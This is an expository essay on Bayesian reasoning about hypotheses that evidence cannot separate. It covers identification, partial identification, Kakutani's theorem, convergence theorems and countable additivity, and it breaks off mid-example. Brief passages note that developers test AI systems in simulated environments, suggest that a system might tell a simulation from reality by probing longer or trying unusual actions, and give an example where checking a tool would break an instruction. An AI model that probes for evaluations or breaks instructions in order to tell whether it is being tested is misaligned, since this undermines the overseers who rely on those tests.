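# Hypotheses that evidence can never separate, and what an AI system should believe about them

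## Bayesian agents and hypotheses that no observation can tell apart

A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner that gives a probability to every hypothesis it entertains and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. On most questions, evidence accumulates in favour of one hypothesis and its probability rises. Enough tosses, for example, will show whether a coin favours heads. But evidence cannot change the relative probabilities of rival hypotheses that give the same probability to everything the agent could ever observe. No experience will show whether a deceiving demon produces all one's experiences, since the demon would produce exactly the same ones. Similar cases arise in physics, economics and artificial intelligence.

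The hypotheses at issue concern how the agent's observations arise. Together with their probabilities they make up the agent's world-model. A hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the agent takes account of some evidence, and a posterior, its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence itself. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

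Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior. The divisor P(E) is the same number for every hypothesis, so it drops out when one posterior is divided by another. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. A head is twice as probable under the first hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 67 heads and 33 tails, the odds have doubled a net 34 times, which multiplies them by about 17 billion. An agent that began at a thousand to one against the first hypothesis would now be almost certain of it.

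*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) adds a second unknown. The coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter (the American five-, ten- and twenty-five-cent pieces), and the agent must work out both its denomination and its bias from the results of the tosses alone. That makes six hypotheses. As before, the tosses can distinguish any two that differ in bias. But a heads-biased nickel and a heads-biased dime both have a 2/3 chance of landing heads on every toss. Their likelihood ratio is 1 for any sequence of tosses, however long, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the tosses never settle the denomination. The example is silly, as Belot says, but serious cases have the same structure and are harder to recognize.

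### What makes two hypotheses inseparable

The agent with the coin only listens, but most agents also act, and their actions affect what they observe. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, has a standard notation for this, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) both use with small differences. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. The sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is its history, or record. A hypothesis about the surroundings assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the record so far and the action just taken. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the record.

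To find how probable a hypothesis H makes the observations in a record h, given the actions, one multiplies step by step:

L(h, H) = P(o₁ | a₁, H) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, H) × … × P(oₙ | a₁o₁…aₙ, H)

The probability of the full record also includes, as a factor, the probability that the policy picks each action. If the agent would choose the same way whichever hypothesis is true, these factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the agent learns nothing from the fact that it chose those actions.

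Two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ are *inseparable* if L(h, H₁) = L(h, H₂) for every finite record h. The records include every possible sequence of actions, so no course of action can tell the hypotheses apart. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) calls this global observational equivalence. The definition covers only finite records because an agent never has any other kind. Whether agreement on all finite records extends to infinite sequences depends on countable additivity, a rule about sums of infinitely many probabilities.

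Whether two hypotheses can be separated depends on the agent and what it can do to find out. Someone who only hears the results of the tosses over the telephone has no way to tell whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, but anyone in the room could pick it up and look.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

People often say that the evidence cannot decide between two hypotheses when they mean something weaker. Sometimes they mean only that the hypotheses are *not separated so far*. A sore throat on Monday fits both a cold and an evening of shouting at a football match, but by Thursday the patient will probably know which caused it. *Epistemic Memory* (Ho, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an embodied agent, such as a robot, that at first sees two objects only as silhouettes. When it moves to a better viewpoint, it can see their materials and tell the hypotheses about them apart, though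 the objects have not changed.

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) defines equivalence by degree. Two environments are m-equivalent if an agent cannot tell during its first m turns which one it is in, and equivalent if that holds for every m. Two environments can therefore match for a million turns and differ on the next. A late-change hypothesis, which matches a familiar pattern up to some step and departs from it afterwards, is m-equivalent to that pattern up to the change but not equivalent to it. Evidence can also fail to separate hypotheses by chance. Five heads and five tails leave the odds between the two biases unchanged, although the hypotheses assign different probabilities to every toss.

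Waiting for more data does not help an agent decide between two hypotheses if its usual actions never produce the observation that would separate them. A commuter who has taken the motorway every day for ten years does not know whether the back road is quicker, and she will not find out by taking the motorway for ten more. Such hypotheses are *separable at a cost*, meaning that they agree on what the agent sees while it acts as usual but differ on the result of some other action. Here that action is trying the back road, which might make her late one morning. The corresponding notion in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* is equivalence relative to a policy, which requires equal likelihoods only for the records that the policy can generate. If the agent's favoured hypothesis is false but equivalent to the truth in this sense, no amount of data gathered under that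 policy can correct the mistake. Similarly, an AI agent that follows an instruction never to send email cannot learn whether its mail tool is connected to a real server or to a dummy that delivers nothing. It could find out by sending one message to an inbox it can also read, but that would break the instruction.

Controlled experiments also rely on assumptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, children who play violent video games behave more aggressively in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, or aggressive children may seek out the games, and we cannot tell which from more data showing the same correlation. If researchers assign the games by coin flip, the difference between the two groups' average behaviour gives the average effect. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, warns that even this requires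 assumptions, such as that participants do not drop out selectively or influence one another.

Some hypotheses differ, but by too little ever to be told apart. An agent that starts from even odds between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.500001 would need about 1.5 trillion tosses, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one. At one toss a second, that would take about 47,000 years. An AI system can run out of evidence much sooner. Suppose a chat model keeps no memory between conversations, and that under one hypothesis half of all users open with a question about code, while under another 51 per cent do. If the hypotheses agree about everything else, the opening message shifts the odds by about 2 per cent, and the rest of the conversation adds no further evidence. Even an endless series of observations may not be enough. If two hypotheses disagree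 only about the first toss, or by amounts that shrink fast enough from toss to toss, the total evidence is limited.

Hypotheses are *strictly inseparable* if no amount of time, action or precision would help tell them apart. The coin on the telephone is one example, provided the caller will only ever report heads and tails. Another is whether the number a stranger thought of this morning, told nobody and then forgot was odd or even. For a computer program, the standard case is exact emulation, where the program may be running directly on a physical machine or inside a second program that imitates the machine and returns the same value for every instruction and every reading of the clock. Here the hypotheses are inseparable because of how the case is defined. Failing to think of a test would be much weaker grounds for calling hypotheses inseparable, since scientists have often found evidence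 that separated hypotheses once thought to be tied.

### Underdetermination and non-identification

Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Descartes's demon is an early example. The modern discussion goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who both conflated two questions that later writers distinguish. The first is which of many beliefs to give up when a prediction fails. The second, called contrastive underdetermination, is whether the same evidence supports several theories equally. Only the second question matters for hypotheses that evidence can never separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes transient underdetermination, where the evidence at hand can't decide between theories, from permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence could.

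Evidence can fail to separate two theories temporarily, as it did with the particle and wave theories of light. According to Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, they gave competing explanations of refraction and other effects for almost a hundred years before an experiment decided between them. In Newton's mechanics the problem is permanent, because the theory makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. According to the theory, no observation could ever reveal that motion.

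Philosophers dispute how far the problem extends. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had made too much of it. Because instruments improve and background assumptions change, they said, a judgment that two theories make the same predictions holds only for the science of the day. They added that theories with identical consequences can still differ in support, because one may follow from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Both points count against casual claims of equivalence, but they have less force against the definition given above. If evidence from elsewhere favours the general theory, and with it one of the two rivals, then the rivals give that evidence different probabilities and were never inseparable. This answer requires the hypotheses to be large, closer to complete accounts of the agent's world than to single laws. Defenders of underdetermination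 similarly apply the idea to whole "systems of the world".

Such rivals are easy to construct. Andre Kukla proposed a recipe that turns any theory T into a rival: the world behaves as T describes when someone observes it, and in some incompatible way otherwise. Kyle Stanford responds that recipes of this kind only repeat Descartes's demon argument, which threatens all knowledge equally. John Earman offered more serious examples from cosmology, including universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. Philip Kitcher and others decline to suspend belief in a theory until someone produces a serious rival to it. That seems a sensible policy for a working physicist, who would have trouble naming such a rival, but it is less helpful where a serious rival is easy to describe.

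Statisticians and economists met this problem in practical work. Lewbel traces the textbook case to the economist Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve. Market data record only the points where supply and demand meet, and many pairs of curves fit the same points. Economists can estimate the slope of the supply curve if they find something that shifts demand but not supply, such as buyers' income. The slope is then the response of quantity to income divided by the response of price to income. If income does not affect demand, both responses are zero and the data cannot determine the slope.

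Formal definitions followed around 1950. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines a parameter of an ordinary statistical model as identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions for the data. *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) extends this to any quantity computed from the parameters, which is identifiable if all observationally equivalent parameter settings give it the same value. By that test, the bias of Belot's coin is identifiable but its denomination is not. Lewbel's test is whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population the data come from, so a larger sample can't make an unidentifiable parameter identifiable.

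Bayesians have sometimes dismissed this problem. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability causes no real difficulty for the Bayesian approach. San Martín and González (2010) call this statement a remarkable example of the controversy and confusion around the subject. Lindley was right that Bayes' rule still gives a posterior, for the coin's denomination as well as its bias, but the odds between a nickel and a dime of the same bias come entirely from the prior.

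AI systems face this problem in an unusually pure form. A person who doubts what she hears on the telephone can go and look, but a language model has only its training, which fixed the numerical weights that govern its responses, and its inputs, which are the text, images and tool results it receives in use. If two accounts of its surroundings would produce the same inputs whatever it did, it has no way to check which is true. Likewise, it cannot distinguish two training histories that end in identical weights and make no difference to any later input. The possibility that its surroundings are simulated is a serious one, because developers routinely test AI systems in simulated inboxes, offices and code repositories. Most of these simulations are imperfect, so a system that cannot yet tell one from the real thing may only need to look longer or try an unusual action.

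## What updating changes and what it leaves as it was

Inseparable hypotheses keep the odds they started with, and the proof takes two lines. Let H₁ and H₂ be inseparable, with positive priors, and let h be any record to which they give positive probability. Then

P(H₁ | h) / P(H₂ | h) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × L(h, H₁) / L(h, H₂)

= P(H₁) / P(H₂)

The first line is the odds form of Bayes' rule, and its last fraction is 1 by the definition of inseparability.

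Evidence can still change the probabilities of individual hypotheses a good deal. Suppose evidence can't separate H₁ from H₂ but can separate both from a rival, H₃. The agent observes something that is four times as probable under each of H₁ and H₂ as under H₃.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.545 |
| H₂ | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.182 |
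| H₃ | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.273 |

The products add up to 0.44, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. H₁ and H₂ have both nearly doubled in probability while H₃ has become less probable, and the ratio of H₁ to H₂ is still 3 to 1. A second observation with the same likelihoods would change the three probabilities to about 0.686, 0.229 and 0.086.

The probability of H₂ can rise without the evidence supporting H₂ in particular. Each time ordinary physics predicts an experiment correctly and some third theory does worse, the probability of ordinary physics goes up. The probability of a demon who imitates ordinary physics goes up by the same factor, so the demon is no more probable relative to physics than before.

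To state the general rule, sort the agent's hypotheses into classes, with two hypotheses in the same class exactly when they are inseparable. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, do this for statistical models. They group together all parameter values that imply the same distribution of data, and they show that a model with one parameter value per group is always identified. If C is the class that contains H, then

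P(H | h) = P(C | h) × P(H | C)

Bayes' rule updates the first factor as evidence comes in. The second factor, H's share of the class's prior, does not depend on the record h. In the example, the probability of the class containing H₁ and H₂ rises from 0.40 to 0.727, while H₁'s share of it stays at three quarters.

A hypothesis's share of its class is also the highest probability that evidence can give it. H₂ has a quarter of its class, so no evidence could raise it above 0.25, even by eliminating H₃. Two agents who agree about the probabilities of the classes but not about the shares within them will always make the same forecasts, because the probability of the next observation depends only on the class probabilities. Their disagreement about the shares will therefore last forever, and they couldn't settle it by betting on what they will see. Bayes' rule preserves these shares but doesn't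 determine what they should have been initially.

### Indirect revision

Many questions we care about cut across these classes. An agent that hears only the toss results over the telephone can't tell a heads-biased nickel from a heads-biased dime. But "the coin is a nickel" includes both heads-biased and tails-biased nickels, which the tosses can tell apart. If the agent thinks nickels are more often heads-biased than dimes are, evidence about the bias will shift its belief about the denomination. This is indirect revision, in which the agent's belief about an unidentified quantity changes because its prior ties that quantity to an identified one.

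In a numerical example without the quarter, the nickel and the dime each start at a probability of 0.50. The agent believes that a nickel is heads-biased with probability 0.8 and a dime with probability 0.3.

| | Heads-biased | Tails-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dime | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the same biases as before, 2/3 and 1/3, a single head raises the probability of the nickel from 0.50 to 0.58. After enough tosses to show that the coin is heads-biased, only the first column matters, and the nickel's probability is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Further tosses don't change it. If the coin had turned out to be tails-biased, the probability would have been 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. The tosses don't change the odds within each column, which remain 8 to 3 in the first and 2 to 7 in the second.

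Florens and Simoni describe the mechanism as averaging the likelihood over the identified quantity. A nickel lands heads with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, which is 0.60, and a dime with probability 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3, which is 0.43. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of 1.38 that raised the probability of the nickel to 0.58. The 0.8 and the 0.3 come from the prior, so this ratio depends partly on prior belief.

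A different prior can therefore make the same evidence shift belief in the opposite direction. A second agent, who thinks that 0.3 of nickels and 0.8 of dimes are heads-biased, would lower its probability for the nickel to 0.27 after hearing the same tosses. A third agent, who thinks bias and denomination are unrelated, would stay at 0.50 throughout. None of them has made a mistake in updating, and more tosses won't make them agree. If the coin is a heads-biased dime, the first agent has moved permanently away from the truth. Neath and Samaniego (1997), in *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models*, ask when Bayesian estimates of quantities that the data can't identify are worth having. The coin example suggests that this depends on how good the agent's reasons are for linking bias to denomination.

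If those grounds are good, indirect revision can remove most of the uncertainty. Suppose someone weighs herself on bathroom scales that may be out by some constant amount. Each reading is her weight plus the scales' error plus random noise, so repeated readings settle only the sum of weight and error. Her prior for her weight is a normal distribution centred on 70 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and her prior for the error is an independent normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If the readings average 75 kg in the long run, her posterior for her weight centres on 74.8 kg, with a standard deviation just under 2 kg. Her weight is still unidentified, but her uncertainty about it has shrunk fivefold. More readings from the same scales won't reduce the remaining uncertainty, though readings from another set could.

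An extreme prior can make an unidentified quantity look fully identified. An agent that is certain every nickel is heads-biased and every dime is tails-biased will learn the denomination from the tosses, but only because it ruled out tails-biased nickels and heads-biased dimes beforehand. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification completely artificial in ordinary models with finitely many parameters. They show that it can arise more naturally in some models with infinitely many unknowns. In those models, the data eventually reveal a whole curve or distribution. The prior treats it as one draw from a random process, and a complete draw can be enough to work out the parameters of that process.

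### Lindley's remark and its critics

Bayesian statisticians have argued for half a century over Lindley's remark that unidentifiability causes them no real difficulty. In 1979 Philip Dawid recast the subject in terms of conditional independence. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, gives the resulting definition. Divide the parameters of a model into θ₁ and θ₂, and let y be the data. Then θ₂ is unidentified if

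P(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = P(θ₂ | θ₁)

This is the result about fixed shares in statistical notation, where θ₁ identifies the class and θ₂ identifies the member within it. The condition holds exactly when the likelihood does not depend on θ₂ given θ₁. As the review points out, P(θ₂ | y) can still differ from P(θ₂), which is why indirect revision is possible.

Lindley's defenders point out that a posterior always exists if the prior is proper, meaning its total probability is 1. Florens and Simoni agree, and add that the simulations statisticians usually use to compute posteriors often explore an unidentified model more efficiently than a version with extra restrictions added to identify it. Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves (2013), in *A Bayesian Look at Nonidentifiability*, also take the Bayesian side, using a simple example, and recommend priors that express real information instead of the diffuse ones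 statisticians often use by default.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but says there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Such quantities exist even where indirect revision is strong, though they may be odd. In the bathroom example, one is the woman's weight minus 25 times the error of the scales. With the priors given above, that combination is statistically independent of the sum that the readings measure, so no number of readings changes her beliefs about it.

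Improper priors, which statisticians use to express ignorance, cause more serious trouble. They have an infinite total, as with a prior that treats every weight on an endless line as equally likely. The data usually turn an improper prior into a proper posterior if the quantity is identified, but may not if it is unidentified. *The Bayesian Way* cites a 1998 result by Ghosh and colleagues that, when the likelihood depends only on θ₁, the joint posterior is proper if and only if the posterior for θ₁ and the prior for θ₂ given θ₁ are both proper. With improper flat priors on both the woman's weight and the scales' error, the readings would fix the sum at 75 kg but leave every way of making up that sum equally likely, including a weight of 1,075 kg on scales that read a tonne too low. There would be no posterior for her weight, so Lindley's remark does not hold for priors of this kind.

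In *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, San Martín (2018) replies to Wechsler and colleagues with a Platonic dialogue. He argues that the Bayesian approach is far from free of identification problems once one cares about what the parameters mean. Neither side disputes the arithmetic, and how much the problem matters seems to depend on what the posterior is for. Predicting the next reading on the scales requires only the sum, which is identified. But if someone wants to know her own weight, the remaining spread in her posterior comes entirely from her prior, and she could easily mistake it for something she had measured.

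The 2022 post *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, takes the middle position that with proper priors "everything's a little bit identified", and nothing is completely identified. This fairly describes the woman's weight, but it is harder to accept for the coin's denomination when the agent thinks bias and denomination are unrelated. In that case the posterior on denomination is a proper 50–50, but the tosses have contributed nothing to it.

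### When data narrow a quantity to a range

Data often narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Economists call such a quantity "partially identified", and the range that would remain with unlimited data is its "identified set". Suppose a survey records people's ages in completed years, and a researcher wants the exact mean age of the population. If the recorded ages average 41.3 in an unlimited sample, the exact mean is between 41.3 and 42.3, because recording completed years removes less than a year from each person's age. Asking more people the same question will not narrow that range.

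Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, analyze the posterior in such models. In their simplest example, the data reveal a number φ, and theory implies only that the quantity of interest θ lies between φ and φ + λ, where λ is known. The data update beliefs about φ but leave the distribution of θ given φ unchanged, an insight they trace to Joseph Kadane's work in 1974. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior for θ approaches the prior for θ given φ, evaluated at the best estimate of φ. With n observations, the approximation error is at most of order 1/√n.

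In the survey, λ is one year. A researcher with a flat prior over the year gets a flat posterior from 41.3 to 42.3, and a central 90 per cent interval from 41.35 to 42.25. A second researcher assumes that birthdays fall evenly through the year, so her prior peaks sharply near 41.8 and her interval is much narrower. Her assumption is quite reasonable, but both researchers have all the data that the survey could supply, and their intervals differ only because of what they assumed about birthdays.

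In identified models, this sort of Bayesian interval agrees in large samples with a frequentist confidence interval, which is built to contain the true value in, say, 90 per cent of repeated samples. Moon and Schorfheide show that the two differ under partial identification. A confidence interval has to achieve its success rate wherever in the range the true value lies, including at the ends, so it extends a little beyond the estimated range. The Bayesian interval can lie strictly inside that range. In the 2012 version of *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, they recommend that researchers report the estimated range and the conditional prior alongside the Bayesian interval, so that readers can see how much of the precision came from the data.

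*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extends the result to a wider family of models, showing that the limiting posterior is related to the prior cut off at the edges of the identified set. Combining separate studies therefore leaves only the values that all of them allow. If a second source of data places the mean age between 41.6 and 42.6, the two sources together narrow the range to 41.6 to 42.3. So we can learn more about a partially identified quantity, but we need a different kind of data to do it.

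The other approach is to infer the identified set itself. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, observe that the prior on θ affects which parts of the set look more probable but not its boundary. An analyst can therefore compute a posterior for the set without specifying a prior on θ, and the resulting intervals again agree with frequentist ones in large samples.

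*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, preliminary paper, August 2026) applies the idea to models of discrete choices, such as whether a firm enters a market. If a town can support one petrol station and two companies are considering it, economic theory may allow either to enter without predicting which one will. Data on who entered then only bound the companies' profits. Tamer and Walker put their prior on the probabilities of the observed choices, which the data do identify. They then compute the set of profit parameters compatible with each posterior draw of those probabilities. They prove that, if the model is correct and some continuity conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the true set as data accumulate. The posterior probability that no parameter value fits also works as a warning that the model is wrong.

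Tamer and Walker present this as an answer to the worry that, in such models, even infinite data never fully revise the prior. It answers that worry for an analyst who wants to know the set, but one who needs to know where in the set the true value lies still depends on the prior, as in Moon and Schorfheide's analysis.

### Hypotheses that differ by less and less

The odds stay fixed only if the likelihoods are exactly equal. But evidence can still fail to decide between hypotheses that disagree about every observation, if their disagreements shrink fast enough. One example compares a fair coin with two others whose bias fades with each toss. On toss n, the *fast-fading* coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(4n), and the *slow-fading* coin with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√n).

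| Toss | Fast-fading coin | Slow-fading coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| 100 | 50.25% | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.000025% | 50.025% |

An endless series of tosses would separate a fair coin from the slow-fading coin but not from the fast-fading one.

A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani draws the line between the two cases. Levin, Pemantle and Peres, in *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing*, state it for coins. Score heads as +1 and tails as −1, and let θₙ be the average score on toss n, which is twice the excess chance of heads. What matters is the sum of the squares θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …, for independent tosses none of which has a certain result. If the sum is infinite, there is a set of infinite sequences that has probability 1 for the biased coin and 0 for the fair one, so a test on the complete sequence would be certain to give the right answer.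 If the sum is finite, any set of sequences that has probability 0 for one coin also has probability 0 for the other, and no such test exists. (Both statements assume countable additivity.)

For the fast-fading coin, θₙ = 1/(2n), so the squares are 1/(4n²) and sum to π²/24, or about 0.41. For the slow-fading coin, θₙ = 1/(2√n), so the squares are 1/(4n). Their sum is a quarter of the harmonic series, which grows without limit.

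A test that weights each toss by its expected bias shows why the squares matter. It adds θₙ for a head and subtracts θₙ for a tail. The total averages zero for a fair coin and the sum of the θₙ² for the biased coin. Its standard deviation is about the square root of that sum in both cases, so the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is also about the square root of the sum. For the fast-fading coin the gap never exceeds 0.64, so its totals always overlap heavily with the fair coin's. For the slow-fading coin the gap grows without limit, but it reaches only 1.9 after a million tosses.

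Counting heads would not reliably distinguish even the slow-fading coin from a fair one. After N tosses, the slow-fading coin has produced on average about √N/2 more heads than a fair coin would, which is one standard deviation of the fair coin's count for any N. The test has to give more weight to the early tosses, where the bias is larger.

The expected amount of evidence can be calculated too. If the fast-fading coin is the true one, toss n changes the logarithm of the odds in its favour by an average of

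½(1 + θₙ) ln(1 + θₙ) + ½(1 − θₙ) ln(1 − θₙ)

which is close to θₙ²/2 when θₙ is small. Summing the approximation over all tosses gives π²/48, or 0.206, and the smaller terms bring the total to 0.212. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. If the fair coin is the true one, the total in its favour is exactly ½ ln(π/2), or 0.226 nats. In either case the infinite series multiplies the odds by a typical factor of only about 1.25. A single head doubled the odds between the heads-biased and tails-biased coins.

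An average could hide a few sequences with very strong evidence, but these are rare. *A Goldbach-Type Problem for Random Multiplicative Functions* (2026), a number theory paper that needs the finite half of Kakutani's theorem, proves that half by bounding the average square of the likelihood ratio. With a fair coin, the ratio of the biased coin's likelihood to the fair coin's averages exactly 1 after any number of tosses. The average of its square is the product of the terms 1 + θₙ², which stays finite if the sum of the θₙ² does. The ratio then converges to a limit whose average is still 1. For the fast-fading coin, the average square never exceeds 1.47. The same method with one higher power shows that an agent starting from even odds has less than a 1 per cent chance of *ever* reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the right coin, whichever coin that is.

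Evidence from the slow-fading coin grows without limit, but very slowly. A million tosses provide about 1.8 nats of evidence on average, which moves even odds to roughly 6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 13 billion tosses, or more than 400 years at one toss a second, so in practice the agent is no better off than with the fast-fading coin.

The two coins differ in how much the prior matters in the end. Suppose one agent starts at even odds and another at 100 to 1. Every toss multiplies both agents' odds by the same number, so the second agent's odds are always 100 times the first's. With the slow-fading coin, both agents eventually approach certainty about the same hypothesis, and the factor of 100 stops mattering. With the fast-fading coin, their odds settle at finite values that still differ by a factor of 100. This is much the same result as if the hypotheses had been inseparable,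 except that the first few tosses moved the odds a little.

*Cameron-Martin theorems for sequences of symmetric Cauchy-distributed random variables* (2016) extends the theorem from coins to any series of independent observations in which neither hypothesis rules out a result that the other allows. The general version uses the average square root of the likelihood ratio for each observation, calculated with the probabilities of the hypothesis in the ratio's denominator. This average is 1 if the two hypotheses agree about that observation and less than 1 if they differ. The complete series separates the hypotheses exactly when the negative logarithms of these averages add up to infinity. For a coin with a small bias, the negative logarithm is about θₙ²/8, so the condition is again that the sum of squares is infinite.

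Without independence, the answer can be more complicated. Levin and colleagues study a sequence of tosses in which a hidden random process determines which coin is used. The coin has a fixed bias θ at certain times, called renewals, and is fair at all other times. The observer sees only heads and tails. Let uₙ be the probability of a renewal at toss n. Harris and Keane had shown that an observer with an infinite record can tell this process from a fair coin if the sum of the uₙ² is infinite, but not if the sum is finite and the bias is small enough. They conjectured that the size of the bias did not matter.

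Levin and colleagues proved that some processes have a critical bias, above which the record separates the hypotheses and below which it does not. This happens because renewals cluster, and a strongly biased coin tossed many times in a row produces long runs of heads more often than a fair coin would. If the renewals thin out quickly enough, with uₙ falling at least as fast as 1/n, there is no such threshold. Even a two-headed coin used at every renewal would then leave no decisive evidence in an infinite record.

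## Convergence in the long run and the role of countable additivity

An endless record will distinguish a fair coin from the slow-fading one but not from the fast-fading one. Several theorems give general conditions under which an endless record settles a question. The best known, which goes back to Paul Lévy in 1937, concerns an agent that makes an endless series of observations, forgets none of them and updates by Bayes' rule. With probability 1, the agent converges to the truth, meaning that its posterior for a hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

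Lévy's theorem requires that the agent's prior obey countable additivity, the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and that the infinite series of observations determine whether the hypothesis is true. "More than half of all tosses land heads in the long run" meets the second condition, although no finite record settles it. Nielsen (2019) points out in *Essays on Learning and Induction* that "The coin is a nickel" doesn't meet this condition, because the tosses carry no information about the coin's denomination.

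Inseparable hypotheses always fail the second condition. A more general form of the theorem still applies to them, but it shows only that the posterior tends to whatever probability the agent would give the hypothesis after seeing the whole infinite series. In the example of the nickel and the dime whose bias was linked to their denomination, this probability was 0.73 for the nickel once the tosses had shown a bias towards heads. The fast-fading coin also fails the second condition.

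In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob applied the same idea to statistical models. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, and different values of the parameter give different distributions. Then, under mild technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true value, except perhaps when the true value lies in a set with prior probability 0. A coin's bias is such a parameter, because different biases give different long-run frequencies of heads.

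In both theorems, "probability 1" means probability 1 according to the agent's own prior. There can be infinite sequences on which the posterior never approaches the truth. These make up the failure set, and the theorems guarantee only that the agent gives it probability 0. The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that this shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. Nielsen drops the "probability 1" qualification and proves that, for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule on a growing record, all posteriors tend to limits if and only if the prior probability of the record stays above some positive number. This condition is hard to meet, because even for fair coin tosses, any particular record of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, which falls below every positive number as n grows.

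### When two agents come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion theorem in 1962 about two agents who see the same evidence. If both priors are countably additive and give probability 0 to exactly the same events, each agent is certain that their opinions will merge. This means that the largest gap between their posteriors, across all questions that the infinite series of observations would settle, shrinks to zero.

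Agents can merge without agreeing about which hypothesis is true. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it is the fast-fading coin. By Kakutani's theorem, they give probability 0 to the same sets of infinite sequences, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. After 10,000 tosses, their probabilities for any event in the remaining tosses differ by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference is this small because the fast-fading coin has become so similar to a fair one, and each agent is still certain of its original hypothesis.

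Nielsen and Rush Stewart worked out what happens when the condition on events of probability 0 fails in one direction. Suppose the first agent gives probability 0.7 to a coin being fair and 0.3 to its landing heads two times in three, while the second agent is certain that it is fair. The first agent then gives probability 0.7 to merging and 0.3 to the largest gap tending to 1, the maximum. In the second case, the first agent approaches certainty that the long-run frequency of heads is 2/3, and the second remains certain that it is 1/2.

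### Two rules for adding probabilities

Finite additivity is the rule that if A and B cannot both happen, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Applying it repeatedly covers any finite number of mutually exclusive events. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite sequence of them:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

An equivalent version of countable additivity is often easier to use. If each event in a sequence is contained in the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities must tend to 0.

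The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who rejected countable additivity, illustrated the difference with a lottery over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... in which every number is equally likely to win. If each number had the same positive probability, enough of them would add up to more than 1, so each must have probability 0. Under countable additivity, the probability that some number wins would then also be 0. But one number is certain to win, so no countably additive probability function fits the lottery.

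A merely finitely additive function does fit this lottery. Each number has probability 0, as does any finite set of numbers, and the full set has probability 1. The winning number is therefore greater than a million, and even greater than a trillion, with probability 1. The events "greater than n" shrink as n grows and no number belongs to all of them, yet their probabilities stay at 1.

### A change that might come later

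A late-change hypothesis is a simple case in which this difference affects learning. Suppose an agent checks an indicator light once a day. The light is either green for ever, or green until some day when it turns red and stays red. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never changes". It gives "changes on day n" the probability

1 / (2n(n + 1))

which is 1/4 for the first day, 1/12 for the second and 1/24 for the third. Each term equals half of 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so most of a long sum cancels. All the terms together add up to 1/2, and the terms after day n add up to 1/(2(n + 1)).

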